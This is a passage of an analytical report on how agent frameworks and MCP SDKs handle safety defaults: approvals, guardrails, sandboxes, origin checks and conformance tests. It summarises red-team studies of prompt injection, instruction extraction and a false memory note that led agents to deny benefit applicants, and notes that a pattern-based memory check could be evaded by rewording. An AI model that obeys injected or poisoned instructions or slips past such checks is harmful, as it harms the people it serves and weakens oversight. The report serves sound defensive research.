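OpenAI's input and output checks, which it calls guardrails, cover less than its approvals do. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that gives the final answer. Neither checks what a specialist agent reads or does in between. Developers can also attach guardrails to individual tools, but OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide for the TypeScript edition, says these don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer. OpenAI's Python guide says they don't apply to hand-offs between agents either.

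Input guardrails also run at the same time as the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may act before the check finishes. In an invented example, a malicious message leads the model to request the deletion of a customer record after two seconds. A guardrail that recognizes the message in one second stops the run in time, but one that takes three seconds raises an error after the record has been deleted. OpenAI acknowledges that tools may already have run by the time the guardrail raises an error. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check to finish.

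OpenAI's examples set it to false, so developers who copy them are safer than those who rely on the default. However, the guardrail in the TypeScript guide's example, which is supposed to block requests for help with math homework, has its condition reversed, so it lets homework through and blocks everything else. *Guardrails and human review* has the same example with the right condition. A developer who tests the code will notice the mistake quickly. An AI that adapts the example to detect malicious requests, and never tests it on one, could produce an agent that accepts malicious requests and blocks all others.

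Anthropic checks text less by default, but Claude Code summarizes web search results before they reach the agent. Anthropic says this reduces the risk from malicious pages. This step would not help with an instruction hidden in a customer's email, because the email doesn't come from a web search.

### Sandboxes

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts an agent in a sandbox by default. In OpenAI's SDK, the developer has to build a different type of agent, `SandboxAgent`, and choose where it runs. The introductory example uses a local option that runs commands on the developer's own machine, inside a restricted directory. Vaughan (2026), in *Agents SDK TypeScript Goes Sandbox-Native*, considers this option fast for development but unsuitable for untrusted code. A developer who opts in and follows the example therefore still has to switch to a stronger option, such as a Docker container or a sandbox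 hosted by another company, before the agent can safely handle files that customers upload.

Developers using the Claude Agent SDK can turn on Claude Code's sandbox with a single setting. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start, but Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. A customer-deletion tool on an MCP server, for example, would still work with the sandbox on. On native Windows, commands run without a sandbox whatever the setting, but developers can use the sandbox by running Claude Code in Windows Subsystem for Linux.

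A company that wants to isolate everything can instead run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic recommends this for high-security deployments, and it works with any framework, regardless of the framework's defaults.

### Logs and step limits

The controls that are on by default also have drawbacks. Version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Python SDK has a default limit of 10 turns and raises an error when an agent reaches it, according to Tessl, which hosts documentation for software packages. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer complains that the error occurs often and that the agent's output is lost even though the agent seems to have done some of the work.

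OpenAI kept the turn limit but made it more flexible. Since version 0.8.0, developers can supply a function that returns a message when the agent runs out of turns. Version 0.10.0 of the TypeScript edition also lets them turn the limit off. This seems like a reasonable way to manage a default that some people dislike, since few developers need to opt out if they can raise the limit or handle the error.

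Anthropic's SDK leaves the limit off by default. According to Anthropic, an agent with a well-defined task will finish on its own, but one told to "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Anthropic calls a spending limit "a good default for production agents", so it is a little odd that the SDK doesn't set one by default. A turn limit wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the customer record, which takes only one turn, but it might stop the agent before it deleted hundreds more.

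OpenAI's log, or trace, records model calls, tool calls, hand-offs and guardrails, so the shop could use it to find out which message led to the deletion. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, this is on by default but unavailable to organizations that use OpenAI's API under a zero-data-retention policy, which presumably include some of the most careful ones. For everyone else, the trace includes the inputs and outputs of models and tools by default, so it can contain the customer data that the shop is trying to protect. The shop can stop recording these inputs and outputs without turning off the whole trace. According to Anthropic's hosting guide, the Claude Agent SDK keeps its session transcripts with the process that runs the agent, so what happens to them depends on how the developer manages the machine it runs on.

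Defaults may also matter less for logging than for any other control. LangChain's tracing is an add-on, yet most respondents to its survey who had agents in production could trace individual steps. There is no comparable evidence that developers are as willing to switch on approval steps.

### Python, TypeScript and .NET

The same framework can offer different protection in different programming languages. OpenAI's Python SDK had no built-in approval step until version 0.8.0, released on February 5, 2026, eleven months after the first release. Until then, Python developers had to write the whole mechanism for pausing and resuming a run themselves.

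OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced sandboxes for Python on April 15. The TypeScript edition had them by May 6, when Vaughan wrote about them, so TypeScript developers waited three weeks at most, which is a minor inconvenience. They also got much the same features, including OpenAI's local, Docker and hosted options.

OpenAI has kept the Python and TypeScript editions closely aligned in later changes. On May 8, it tightened the local sandbox in Python so that developers must explicitly grant access before an agent's workspace can include files from outside a base directory. It made the same change in TypeScript. The release that let TypeScript developers switch off the turn limit also aligned that edition's MCP settings with Python's.

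The Claude Agent SDK has more lasting differences, and they favor TypeScript:

- If a developer pre-approves a tool and thereby disables their own callback, the TypeScript edition prints a warning. The warning is specific to Node.js, the program that runs TypeScript code on a server, so a Python developer who makes the same mistake doesn't get it.
- From version 0.3.301, a TypeScript developer can mark a tool "always ask". Anthropic explains that the tool then can't be pre-approved through `allowed_tools`, which removes the trap in the unpaid-invoices example. Python has no such field.
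- TypeScript developers can tell the SDK to deny every call that would otherwise lead to a question for the callback. Python developers can get nearly the same result with a permission mode called `dontAsk`.

A Python developer can build equivalent checks with hooks, so these differences mainly affect people who don't know they need them. This is still a disadvantage, because defaults and warnings are meant for those people.

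LangChain has an approval step in both Python and JavaScript. The JavaScript step dates from version 1.0, according to LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*. A newer mode pauses each call separately instead of collecting them into one request. It requires version 1.4.6 in Python, and in JavaScript it requires version 1.5.18 and a newer version of the function that creates agents. The two editions number their releases separately, so the higher number doesn't mean JavaScript got the feature later.

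Microsoft released version 1.0 of its framework for both Python and .NET on April 3, 2026, giving .NET teams a framework that its maintainers treat as equal to the Python one. Java and Go teams have fewer options among these vendors. OpenAI documents its Agents SDK for Python and TypeScript, the same two languages that Anthropic supports. LlamaIndex, a framework for agents that work with documents, has deprecated the TypeScript edition of its Workflows package and directs users to the Python one.

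A team's programming language seems to matter less than its vendor. Switching from Python to TypeScript within OpenAI's SDK now changes little. But if a team keeps the same language and switches from OpenAI's SDK to Anthropic's, that changes whether the agent can delete a customer record without asking. The language can still limit which vendors a team can choose.

### The case for leaving controls off

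Maintainers have some good reasons for making controls opt-in. Anthropic argues that "not every deployment needs maximum security". A developer who runs an agent on a laptop has different needs from a company that handles many customers' data. A framework's maintainers can't tell which of the two is using it, or whether a function called `process_record` reads a record or destroys it. If the framework paused for approval before every tool call, a person would have to approve even a weather lookup.

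This is a strong argument against pausing every call by default, but it doesn't show that the default should be to pause none. OpenAI could remove the default and make developers write `needs_approval=True` or `needs_approval=False` for each tool, which is a short decision. Some developers would write `False` every time without thinking, but a colleague reviewing the code would see that setting on a tool that deletes things. OpenAI could also follow Anthropic's approach, which lets an agent read files in its working directory freely and asks for approval only before riskier actions.

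Approval steps also need someone to respond, and a framework has no default way to identify or reach that person. If an agent that processes orders overnight started pausing for approval, nobody would notice until morning. Anthropic denies calls when there is no one to ask, so the agent can continue with whatever else it is allowed to do. But a new developer's first custom tool may then not work until they have learned about permissions, so a company that wants people to try its framework might not want this default.

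The stated reason for running OpenAI's input guardrails in parallel is latency. Waiting for a one-second check makes an agent start one second later, which customers may notice in a live chat. However, an input guardrail checks the user's message once per run, while the agent may make many model calls, so the delay is a small share of the time a longer task takes. A framework could also start the model immediately and hold back only the tool calls until the check is complete. With the invented figures from before, the model takes two seconds to request its first tool, so a one-second check would cause no delay. A three-second check would delay the deletion by one second, which seems acceptable.

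False alarms are a better reason for caution, because Claude Code's users often bypassed approvals. The forum complaint about turn limits shows similar annoyance with a control that interrupts useful work. But a shop's agent that pauses only for deletions might do so a few times a day, far less often than a coding agent.

OpenAI explicitly gives developers some of the responsibility for safety. Its coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that can assess risky actions. In its advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI warns that applications built on the Agents SDK don't inherit that reviewer and that developers need to add their own. It has published the reviewer's policy as a helpful example. But the developers who most need the advice are the least likely to read it, and OpenAI knows far more than most of them about how agents go wrong.

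Commercial interests may also play a part, since a vendor that sells a control separately has less reason to include it in a free framework. Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection are available to agents deployed through its own cloud service, and LangChain sells the product that logs what its agents do. Neither company gives commercial interests as a reason for its defaults.

Finally, changing a default can break software that already works. LangChain recommends its newer approval mode for all new agents but won't make it the default until the next major release, when developers expect to adjust their code. Until then, developers who miss the recommendation get the older mode.

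Maintainers can change defaults faster when they want to. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.6.0, in November 2025, changed how much of a conversation one agent passes to the next by default. Version 0.7.0 reversed that default nine weeks later. Anthropic also reversed a default in its Python SDK. An earlier release stopped loading settings files automatically, because Anthropic wanted applications to behave the same way on every machine, but the SDK now loads a project's settings by default again, including any permission rules in them. Two companies that use the same framework in the same language can therefore have different protection because one of them hasn't updated.

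## One protocol in five languages: the MCP libraries

Agent frameworks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of programming language. MCP comes closer to a fair test because it has one specification and ten official SDKs, each for a different language. The shared specification therefore can't explain differences in how those SDKs protect users.

In December 2025, the TypeScript and Python MCP SDKs turned on a protection against malicious websites for many of their users. Rust developers got a similar protection in April 2026 and Ruby developers in July, although the specification had required one in every language all along.

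### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP splits the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model, such as the online shop's customer service agent. It creates one client for each server it connects to. A server offers tools, data or prompt templates.

The host can start a server as a process on the user's computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). A server can also accept requests over HTTP, as a website does.

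Most developers rely on an SDK to decode these messages, check their form and pass them to the developer's own functions. If the SDK omits a check, servers built on it lack that check too, unless their developers notice and add it. An SDK works like a framework in this way, but its defaults also reach agents built without a framework. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 97 million monthly downloads for the Python and TypeScript SDKs combined, though automated builds inflate such counts.

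Different organizations maintain the SDKs, which probably explains some of the variation. A course from the AI company Hugging Face lists Anthropic as the maintainer for TypeScript and Python, the Spring AI team for Java, JetBrains for Kotlin and Microsoft for C#.

### A fix that reached one language at a time

In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send requests to a server on the visitor's own computer, despite the browser rules that normally prevent this. If the server requires no authentication and doesn't check where requests come from, the attacker can use its tools just as the user can. For example, if a programmer at the shop is testing a refund server on a laptop, a malicious page open in the programmer's browser might be able to issue refunds.

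Browsers add an Origin header that names the website sending a request, so a server can reject requests from websites it doesn't recognize. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the current specification, requires servers to check this header but only recommends that they authenticate callers. The Origin requirement also appears in the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), dated November 5 of that year.

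| SDK | Before the fix | Fixed in | Date | What the fix covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Opt-in | 1.24.0 | Advisory of December 2, 2025 | Servers created with `createMcpExpressApp()` on localhost |
| Python | Opt-in | 1.23.0 | Advisory of December 2, 2025 | Servers created with `FastMCP()` on localhost |
| Go | Off by default | 1.4.0 | Advisory of April 1, 2026 | Servers created with either HTTP handler on localhost |
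| Java | Absent | 1.0.0 | Database entry of April 7, 2026 | Adds the missing Origin check |
| Rust | Absent | 1.4.0 | Release of April 9, 2026 | All requests to the SDK's HTTP server |

The first fixes came almost 13 months after the first version of the specification. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classes the flaw in the TypeScript SDK as an insecure default (*CVE-2025-66414*) and the one in the Java SDK as a failure to validate the origin of requests (*CVE-2026-35568*, 2026). A sixth SDK, for Ruby, had the same problem until version 0.23.0, according to DevGuard's July 30 advisory, *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026).

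Python's new default covers only some ways of starting a server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), a developer who calls `FastMCP()` and runs the server on localhost gets the protection automatically, but one who builds a server from the SDK's lower-level parts still has to configure it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes a similar exception for custom setups in TypeScript. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) suggests that Go's default is broader, since it applies to both of the Go SDK's HTTP handlers.

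The Rust fix in version 1.4.0 checks the Host header, which names the server that the browser is trying to reach. It does not check the Origin header, although the specification requires this. OSV's *rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport has a DNS rebinding vulnerability* (2026) explains that the Host check is enough to stop the attack and that the maintainers are treating the Origin check as a later improvement.

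In Java, protection also depended on which framework, if any, a team used on top of the SDK. According to Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, the flaw didn't affect servers built with Spring AI, because that framework already checked the Origin header.

For about four months, a TypeScript developer who took the simplest route had a protection that a Rust developer lacked. This is good evidence that protection can depend on language, but the case is fairly narrow. The attack works only on HTTP servers that require no authentication, and it doesn't affect stdio.

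This control interrupts nobody during normal use, but a public server on version 1.4.0 of the Rust library rejects requests addressed to its own domain name until the developer adds that name to its list of permitted hosts. The security company Rapid7 describes an MCP server product whose maintainers avoided this problem by leaving its lists of permitted hosts and origins open to everyone. Existing setups kept working, and anyone who starts the server with an open list sees a warning.

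### 1,270 reported omissions

The Origin check is one requirement among many. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) divided the mid-2025 specification into 275 clauses and looked for each one in all ten SDKs. Only 59 clauses, or 21.5%, are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are required in certain circumstances, and the other 138 are recommendations or options.

The program first listed each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the SDK calls them. A language model then searched the list for code that implemented each clause and read the relevant parts of the source. It reported 1,270 omissions.

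Human reviewers checked 20 reported omissions and 20 apparently implemented clauses from each SDK. Of the 200 reported omissions, 28 (14%) were false positives, and the program had missed 27 omissions among the other 200 clauses. The last column of this table applies each SDK's own error rates to its results. The tiers are the MCP project's current ratings of its SDKs, where 1 is the highest (Model Context Protocol, *SDKs*).

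| SDK | Tier | Omissions reported, of 275 clauses | Rough estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 93 | 70 |
| TypeScript | 1 | 82 | 90 |
| Go | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| C# | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| Rust | 1 | 116 | 110 |
| Java | 2 | 106 | 110 |
| Ruby | 2 | 167 | 160 |
| Kotlin | 3 | 147 | 150 |
| Swift | 3 | 170 | 200 |
| PHP | 3 | 211 | 200 |

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, leaving a total of about 1,290. Python's figure changes the most in proportion, because reviewers checked 20 of its reported omissions and found that 7 were wrong. With such small samples, an individual estimate could be off by 30 or so. (The PHP figures also contain a mistake, since the reported omissions and implemented clauses add up to 284.) But the difference between Python and Swift is far too big to be due to these errors, so how much of the specification an SDK implements depends heavily on its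 language.

Yang and colleagues blame the gaps on the specification's many optional clauses, but their own counts don't support this. Across the ten SDKs, the program reported as missing 275 of 590 unconditional requirements (47%) and 995 of 2,160 other clauses (46%). One of their recommendations is to turn the most important optional clauses into requirements, but SDK developers seem to skip requirements just as often, as the slow arrival of the Origin check also suggests.

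The program also assessed whether an attacker could exploit each omission, and labeled 1,265 of the 1,270 (99.6%) as exploitable. This test filters out very little because an omission passes if the missing clause would have limited the content or timing of a message, and nearly any rule about messages limits one or the other. The test removed only five cases, although the measured error rate implies that well over a hundred of the reported omissions weren't omissions.

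One of the paper's main examples shows another weakness. The specification recommends that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK does this automatically, whereas the Python SDK has a function for it but doesn't call it when a developer adds a tool. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could exploit the missing notification by rewriting a tool's description to include instructions for the model. But whoever controls a malicious server can omit the notification with any SDK.

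Another omission in the Python SDK looks more serious. Before sending an access token to a server, the client checked that the token existed and hadn't expired, but not that the server's own authorization service had issued it. One server could therefore receive a token meant for another. The SDK runs on the user's side here, so a check in it can protect the user from a malicious server. The maintainers gave this report their highest priority, P0. They gave their lowest, P3, to a report that developers couldn't configure how often the SDK sends test messages, although the program had labeled both omissions exploitable.

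The researchers submitted 26 reports in total, and maintainers acknowledged 20. Python accounted for 20 of the 26 reports but only 7% of the omissions, although the researchers describe the reports as a random sample. The acknowledgments show that some of the 1,270 problems are real, but not how many.

### Two gaps on 32 public servers

Sun and colleagues reported far fewer gaps, with better evidence for each. They tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 specification. Their tool compared the specification's machine-readable rules with the SDK's, and used a language model to look for violations of rules written in prose. It then tested each suspected gap in the machine-readable rules by giving the SDK an invalid value. The Python SDK, for example, accepted 1001 for a field that must be a number between 0 and 1.

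The Python SDK has 13 confirmed gaps and the TypeScript SDK has 19, all reproduced by the SDKs' developers. Seven gaps occur in both SDKs, six only in Python and twelve only in TypeScript. The difference comes partly from the libraries each SDK uses to check data. The Python SDK checks the format of some web addresses that the TypeScript SDK accepts as ordinary text, while the TypeScript SDK enforces some number ranges that the Python SDK ignores.

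The confirmation step is another reason to be careful with the 1,270 omissions. The language model flagged 39 possible violations of the prose rules, but only five were confirmed by a review of the complete code and, where possible, a live test. In one case, the code the model had read seemed to lack a check, but another layer of the SDK rejected the invalid request. Yang and colleagues had people review a sample of their results but didn't test each omission.

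The MCP project's official test suite found none of the 32 problems. Both SDKs passed all 42 checks that applied to them. The suite mostly sends valid messages to a running server and checks the replies, so it can't easily show whether the server would reject invalid messages.

To find out whether gaps in an SDK affect real servers, Sun and colleagues tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. During the handshake that opens a connection, a client can give the addresses of its website and an icon. The researchers sent malformed addresses in both fields. All 32 servers that completed the handshake accepted both.

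This is direct evidence that the servers inherited the gaps from the SDK, because the researchers found the gaps in its code first and then saw them on every server they tested. The servers came from different companies, which are unlikely to have all made the same two mistakes independently. However, the researchers had no comparison group of servers built without the SDK. Some of those might accept the same addresses, since few developers would think to check a client's icon.

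The two gaps are minor. A malformed icon address has no effect until a program tries to display or open it, and the server in the shop example doesn't need to do either. The test also provides little evidence about more important checks. When the researchers sent a malformed identifier in a request to read data, 15 of the 21 servers that supported such requests rejected it. Another five looked for the data and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request. Many developers had apparently added their own checks where a bad value could matter more.

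These results are for older versions of the protocol and SDKs. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed the handshake, so clients now identify themselves with each request. By mid-2026 the project was also testing version 2 of both SDKs, which may have closed some of the gaps.

### Servers without OAuth

OAuth is a standard way for a user to let a program act on an account without giving it the password. MCP makes OAuth optional, so a server without it can still follow the specification. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) audited 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

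That number makes the situation look worse than it is. Padilla didn't test servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, which removed many of the better-protected ones from the sample. Some of the 380 also required another credential, such as an API key. In one of the study's four scans, the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credential of any kind.

Some of those were surely meant to be open, since a server that searches public documentation doesn't need to authenticate its users. Padilla has no data on what the operators intended, but the same scan rated 41 of the 464 servers as critical, which Padilla describes as offering shell commands without authentication. A few of these might be demonstrations in disposable sandboxes, but most operators probably wouldn't want to let strangers run commands on their machines. A reasonable guess is that between 9 and 23%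 of the servers that answered were open by mistake.

A much larger study, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), found a lower share among servers in the public MCP registry. It searched the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest security problems and flagged 9.57% for accepting network connections without authentication. A manual check of 42 of these results found that 71% were correct, which lowers the share to about 7%. Many servers in the registry run only on a user's own computer, so it makes sense that the share is smaller than among servers already on the internet.

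Padilla blames the defaults, because the easiest way to create an HTTP server produces one without authentication. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare servers by SDK or by how their developers created them, so it can't show that a different default would have changed the result or that the programming language made any difference.

Padilla recommends that SDKs turn OAuth on by default for HTTP servers. That is harder than adding an Origin check because OAuth needs a service that can identify users, which an SDK can't supply. An SDK could instead refuse connections from other computers until the developer either sets up authentication or explicitly marks the server as public. The documentation server would then need one extra line of code, and developers could no longer expose a shell to other computers just by forgetting to set up authentication.

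### Conformance tests and SDK tiers

Until recently, a team choosing an SDK had no standard way to find out whether it supported OAuth or any other feature. Harper and Weinberger proposed in *SDKs Tiering System* (2025) that the MCP project test and rate its SDKs. The tests became available on January 23, 2026, and the ratings followed a month later (Model Context Protocol, *SDK Tiering System*).

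A Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable test, a Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of them, and a Tier 3 SDK has no minimum. An SDK can lose its tier if it fails tests for four weeks in a row. Five SDKs are now in Tier 1, up from four in the middle of the year.

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* gives the results of an August 2026 audit in which the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 involved OAuth. A PHP team whose agent has to log in to other companies' servers would do well to choose another language or write the OAuth code itself. The audit also gave the SDK's maintainers a specific list of problems to fix.

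Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires maintainers to fix critical bugs within seven days for Tier 1 libraries and two weeks for Tier 2. A security flaw counts as critical if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The DNS rebinding flaw scored 8.1 in TypeScript, Python and Go, and 8.8 in Rust, but only 6.9 in Ruby. Ruby's maintainers could therefore have treated much the same flaw as less urgent without breaking the rules.

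It is unclear whether the tests have made SDKs safer. The Go, Java and Rust fixes for DNS rebinding came in the months after the tests, but the December advisories for TypeScript and Python would have given other maintainers enough reason to check their own code. An SDK can also get a perfect score without enforcing every rule, as the gaps in the Python and TypeScript SDKs show.

A newer rule from the Model Context Protocol project should make the tests more thorough. Anyone who proposes a change to how the protocol behaves must now supply tests for it, and either match each requirement and recommendation to a test or explain why it has none. This should make it harder for an SDK to omit a new safety check unnoticed. But the rule applies only to changes, so requirements already in the specification get a test only if someone decides to write one.

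## Tests of whether the choice of framework changes safety

A missing control matters only if it changes what agents do under attack. Researchers can check this by building the same agent in several frameworks and attacking every version. In most such tests, changing the model affects the results much more than changing the framework. One study found a gap of more than 20 percentage points between two frameworks, but the frameworks' defaults probably didn't cause it.

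### A university assistant built twice

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built two versions of an assistant for university students, one in Microsoft's AutoGen framework and one in CrewAI. Each version has a coordinating agent and six specialists for areas such as registration, finances and academic advice. Between them, the agents can query a database of invented student records, search the web and run Python code in a container.

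The researchers ran each of 13 attacks once on each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 runs. Seven attacks were meant to make the agents reveal their instructions, their tools or the other agents' roles. Most of the rest targeted internal network addresses, secrets in files or the student database.

| Model | Attacks refused on AutoGen, of 13 | Attacks refused on CrewAI, of 13 |
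|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |
| All models | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) |

A simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred such studies. That test assumes 130 independent runs, but the same attacks and models appear on both frameworks. Matching each run with its counterpart gives 14 pairs in which the attack succeeded only on CrewAI and none in which it succeeded only on AutoGen. This is strong evidence about these five models and 13 attacks, but someone choosing a framework also wants to know about other models, and five is a small sample. All five were safer on AutoGen, and chance alone would make all five safer on the same framework in one study out of 16. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for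 10 of the 14 differences.

Most of those 14 differences also involve no clear harm. Nine come from the attacks that ask agents to describe themselves, which can help an attacker but don't harm a student directly. One comes from a baseline request for student data that the paper itself calls legitimate. In another, Grok 2 made up a secret instead of finding one, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. In the remaining three, only the CrewAI version did something clearly harmful.

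The definition of a refusal is generous too, because it includes runs in which the agents looped without making progress, which happened mostly with Nova Pro. An agent that gets stuck doesn't carry out the attack, but it might also get stuck on a student's question.

### Architecture or default?

The two versions pass work between agents differently. In AutoGen, the coordinator hands the whole conversation to a specialist, which then takes over. In CrewAI, the coordinator stays in charge and gives specialists smaller tasks, which it often rewords. Nguyen and Husain argue that AutoGen's design is safer because each hand-off gives a model another chance to refuse, and because the specialist sees the attacker's original message.

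This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. It also can't easily explain three of the 14 differences, which come from requests that the coordinator was supposed to answer without a specialist. The wording of the attacks might explain some of the gap instead. One of the paper's AutoGen transcripts shows a request phrased in terms of delegating, CrewAI's term, although AutoGen's agents "transfer" work. A request worded for one framework may work less well on the other.

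The researchers chose how agents pass work in each version, and neither framework's maintainers could turn that design on as a safety control. One of the paper's six kinds of refusal does involve the framework itself, which sometimes blocked an invalid tool call, but the paper gives no count of these cases.

The result is also dated. Four of the five models are from 2024, and Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with its Agent Framework.

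### Attacks that worked on both frameworks

The university study extended *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* (2025), which had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For that earlier study, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant in both CrewAI and AutoGen with the same instructions, models and tools. The team tried nine attacks, including stealing credentials and reading another user's data. It concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and blamed poor design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools.

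The two studies are compatible because Unit 42 showed that attacks could work on both frameworks, while Nguyen and Husain counted how often they did. If an attack succeeded nine times in ten on one framework and three times in ten on the other, both findings would hold. Unit 42 also wrote separate requests for each framework where necessary, as a determined attacker would.

Some of Unit 42's attacks exploited ordinary software flaws in tools that both versions shared. If a database tool returns any customer's record to anyone who supplies the right number, changing frameworks won't fix it. But a "misconfiguration" can also be a protection that the framework leaves off by default. For example, Unit 42 recommends restricting a code interpreter's network access. If neither framework does this by default, both versions will have the same weakness, and comparing them will show no difference.

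This conclusion suits Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for agents built with any framework and advertises them in the report. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) claims to support the conclusion, but it tested a restaurant receptionist in CrewAI and a stock adviser in AutoGen, so it can't separate the effect of the framework from the effect of the task.

### Six principles that no framework met by default

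*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) looked for protections in the code and documentation of LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, auditing each against six principles. It found that none of the frameworks met any of the principles by default.

| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy check between the model's decision and the action | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
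| Limits for each session on tools, arguments and rates | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
| A check on everything the agent writes to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security checks wherever data moves between parts of the agent | Opt-in | Absent | Opt-in |
| Verifiable credentials, such as signatures, on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Opt-in |
| Monitoring that detects unusual behavior and contains it | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |

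If this is right, a developer who keeps the default settings gets none of these six protections from any of the three frameworks, so switching between them won't help. The frameworks do differ in how many protections a developer can turn on. OpenAI's SDK offers some version of five, while AutoGPT offers only one.

The audit is strict in some places and lenient in others. OpenAI's SDK has logging and a turn limit on by default, but neither satisfies the monitoring principle, which requires automatic detection of anomalies. The SDK also fails on memory because it has no built-in memory layer, although that leaves nothing in the framework for an attacker to corrupt. But it is rated "opt-in" for authenticated messages even though, according to the audit, its hand-offs have no cryptographic verification. Two people scored all 18 combinations and agreed fairly well, but they applied the same debatable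 criteria.

The audit did not include the Claude Agent SDK, which denies unapproved tool calls by default, a behavior close to the policy check in the first row. There is therefore stronger evidence that frameworks all lack memory checks than that they all lack approval steps.

### One false note in a benefits agent's memory

Hossain and colleagues also tested what can happen without a memory check. They used LangChain to build an agent that approves or denies applications for welfare benefits. Applicants qualify if their income is under $40,000 and their household has more than two people. In each run, the agent handled 40 invented applications from five regions. At the eleventh application, the researchers added a false policy note to the agent's memory, with an instruction to deny people from one region with incomes below $30,000.

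With a small open model, Qwen-2.5 3B, the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of the targeted applicants, and its overall accuracy fell from 91% to 56%. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the note every time it applied, but their accuracy fell only from 100% to 87.5% (five wrong decisions out of 40) because they handled everyone else correctly. Someone watching only overall accuracy might miss the problem, especially in a larger system where the targeted group is a smaller share of applicants.

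The researchers then added two checks. The memory check took 0.016 milliseconds and rejected the false note. The tool-call check took 0.129 milliseconds and stopped all 100 attempts to read or write forbidden files or contact outside services. All 100 had succeeded without it. Together the checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds per call, so leaving them out would save little time.

The memory check may be much easier to evade than these results suggest. It looks for fixed patterns, such as an instruction to deny people from a particular region, and the same researchers wrote both the patterns and the attack. They acknowledge that different wording could defeat it. In a later test with GPT-4o-mini and more complicated eligibility rules, the false note still changed one in six of the targeted decisions.

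The tool-call check would make a better default because it compares tools and file paths with a list of permitted ones, so rewording a request doesn't help an attacker. But the developer has to supply the list. Every attack worked on every model before the check was added, so the test probably gave the models little opportunity to refuse.

The samples are small too. With 40 applications spread over five regions, each run probably had about eight applicants from the targeted region. The runtime test covered only LangChain, so it shows the danger of a missing check but doesn't compare frameworks.

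### GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared frameworks by running six models on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, a cloud platform for agents. Most of the researchers work for Vectara's developer. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. The tools work normally in 398 of them. In the other 182, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, incomplete data or a prompt injection. To pass, an agent must call the right tools and give the right answer, so the score measures reliability more than resistance to attack.

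LangChain averaged 70.0 across the six models, Vectara 69.2 and LlamaIndex 69.0. The models' averages across the three frameworks ranged from 64.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 74.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the framework changed any one model's score by at most 3.7 points.

The researchers then added three checks to LlamaIndex. Before a tool runs, another model checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary step, and whether the call is redundant. For example, an online shop's agent might fail the second check if it tried to issue a refund without first looking up the order. If a call fails a check, the agent gets feedback and can retry up to twice before the framework blocks the call and alerts a person.

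These checks raised scores by between 2.8 and 7.7 points, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, they fixed 30 of 151 failures and turned only 2 of 429 successes into failures. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less reliable. It changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 5.5.

For all six models, the checks helped more than moving from the worst framework to the best. So frameworks can affect how agents behave, and the three scored alike at least partly because none of them came with checks this effective. But the checks require extra model calls before each step, which take far longer than a fraction of a millisecond. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the checks, generated the scenarios and judged the results, so it may have steered agents toward answers that it would later mark as correct.

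### Poisoned tools in 11 frameworks

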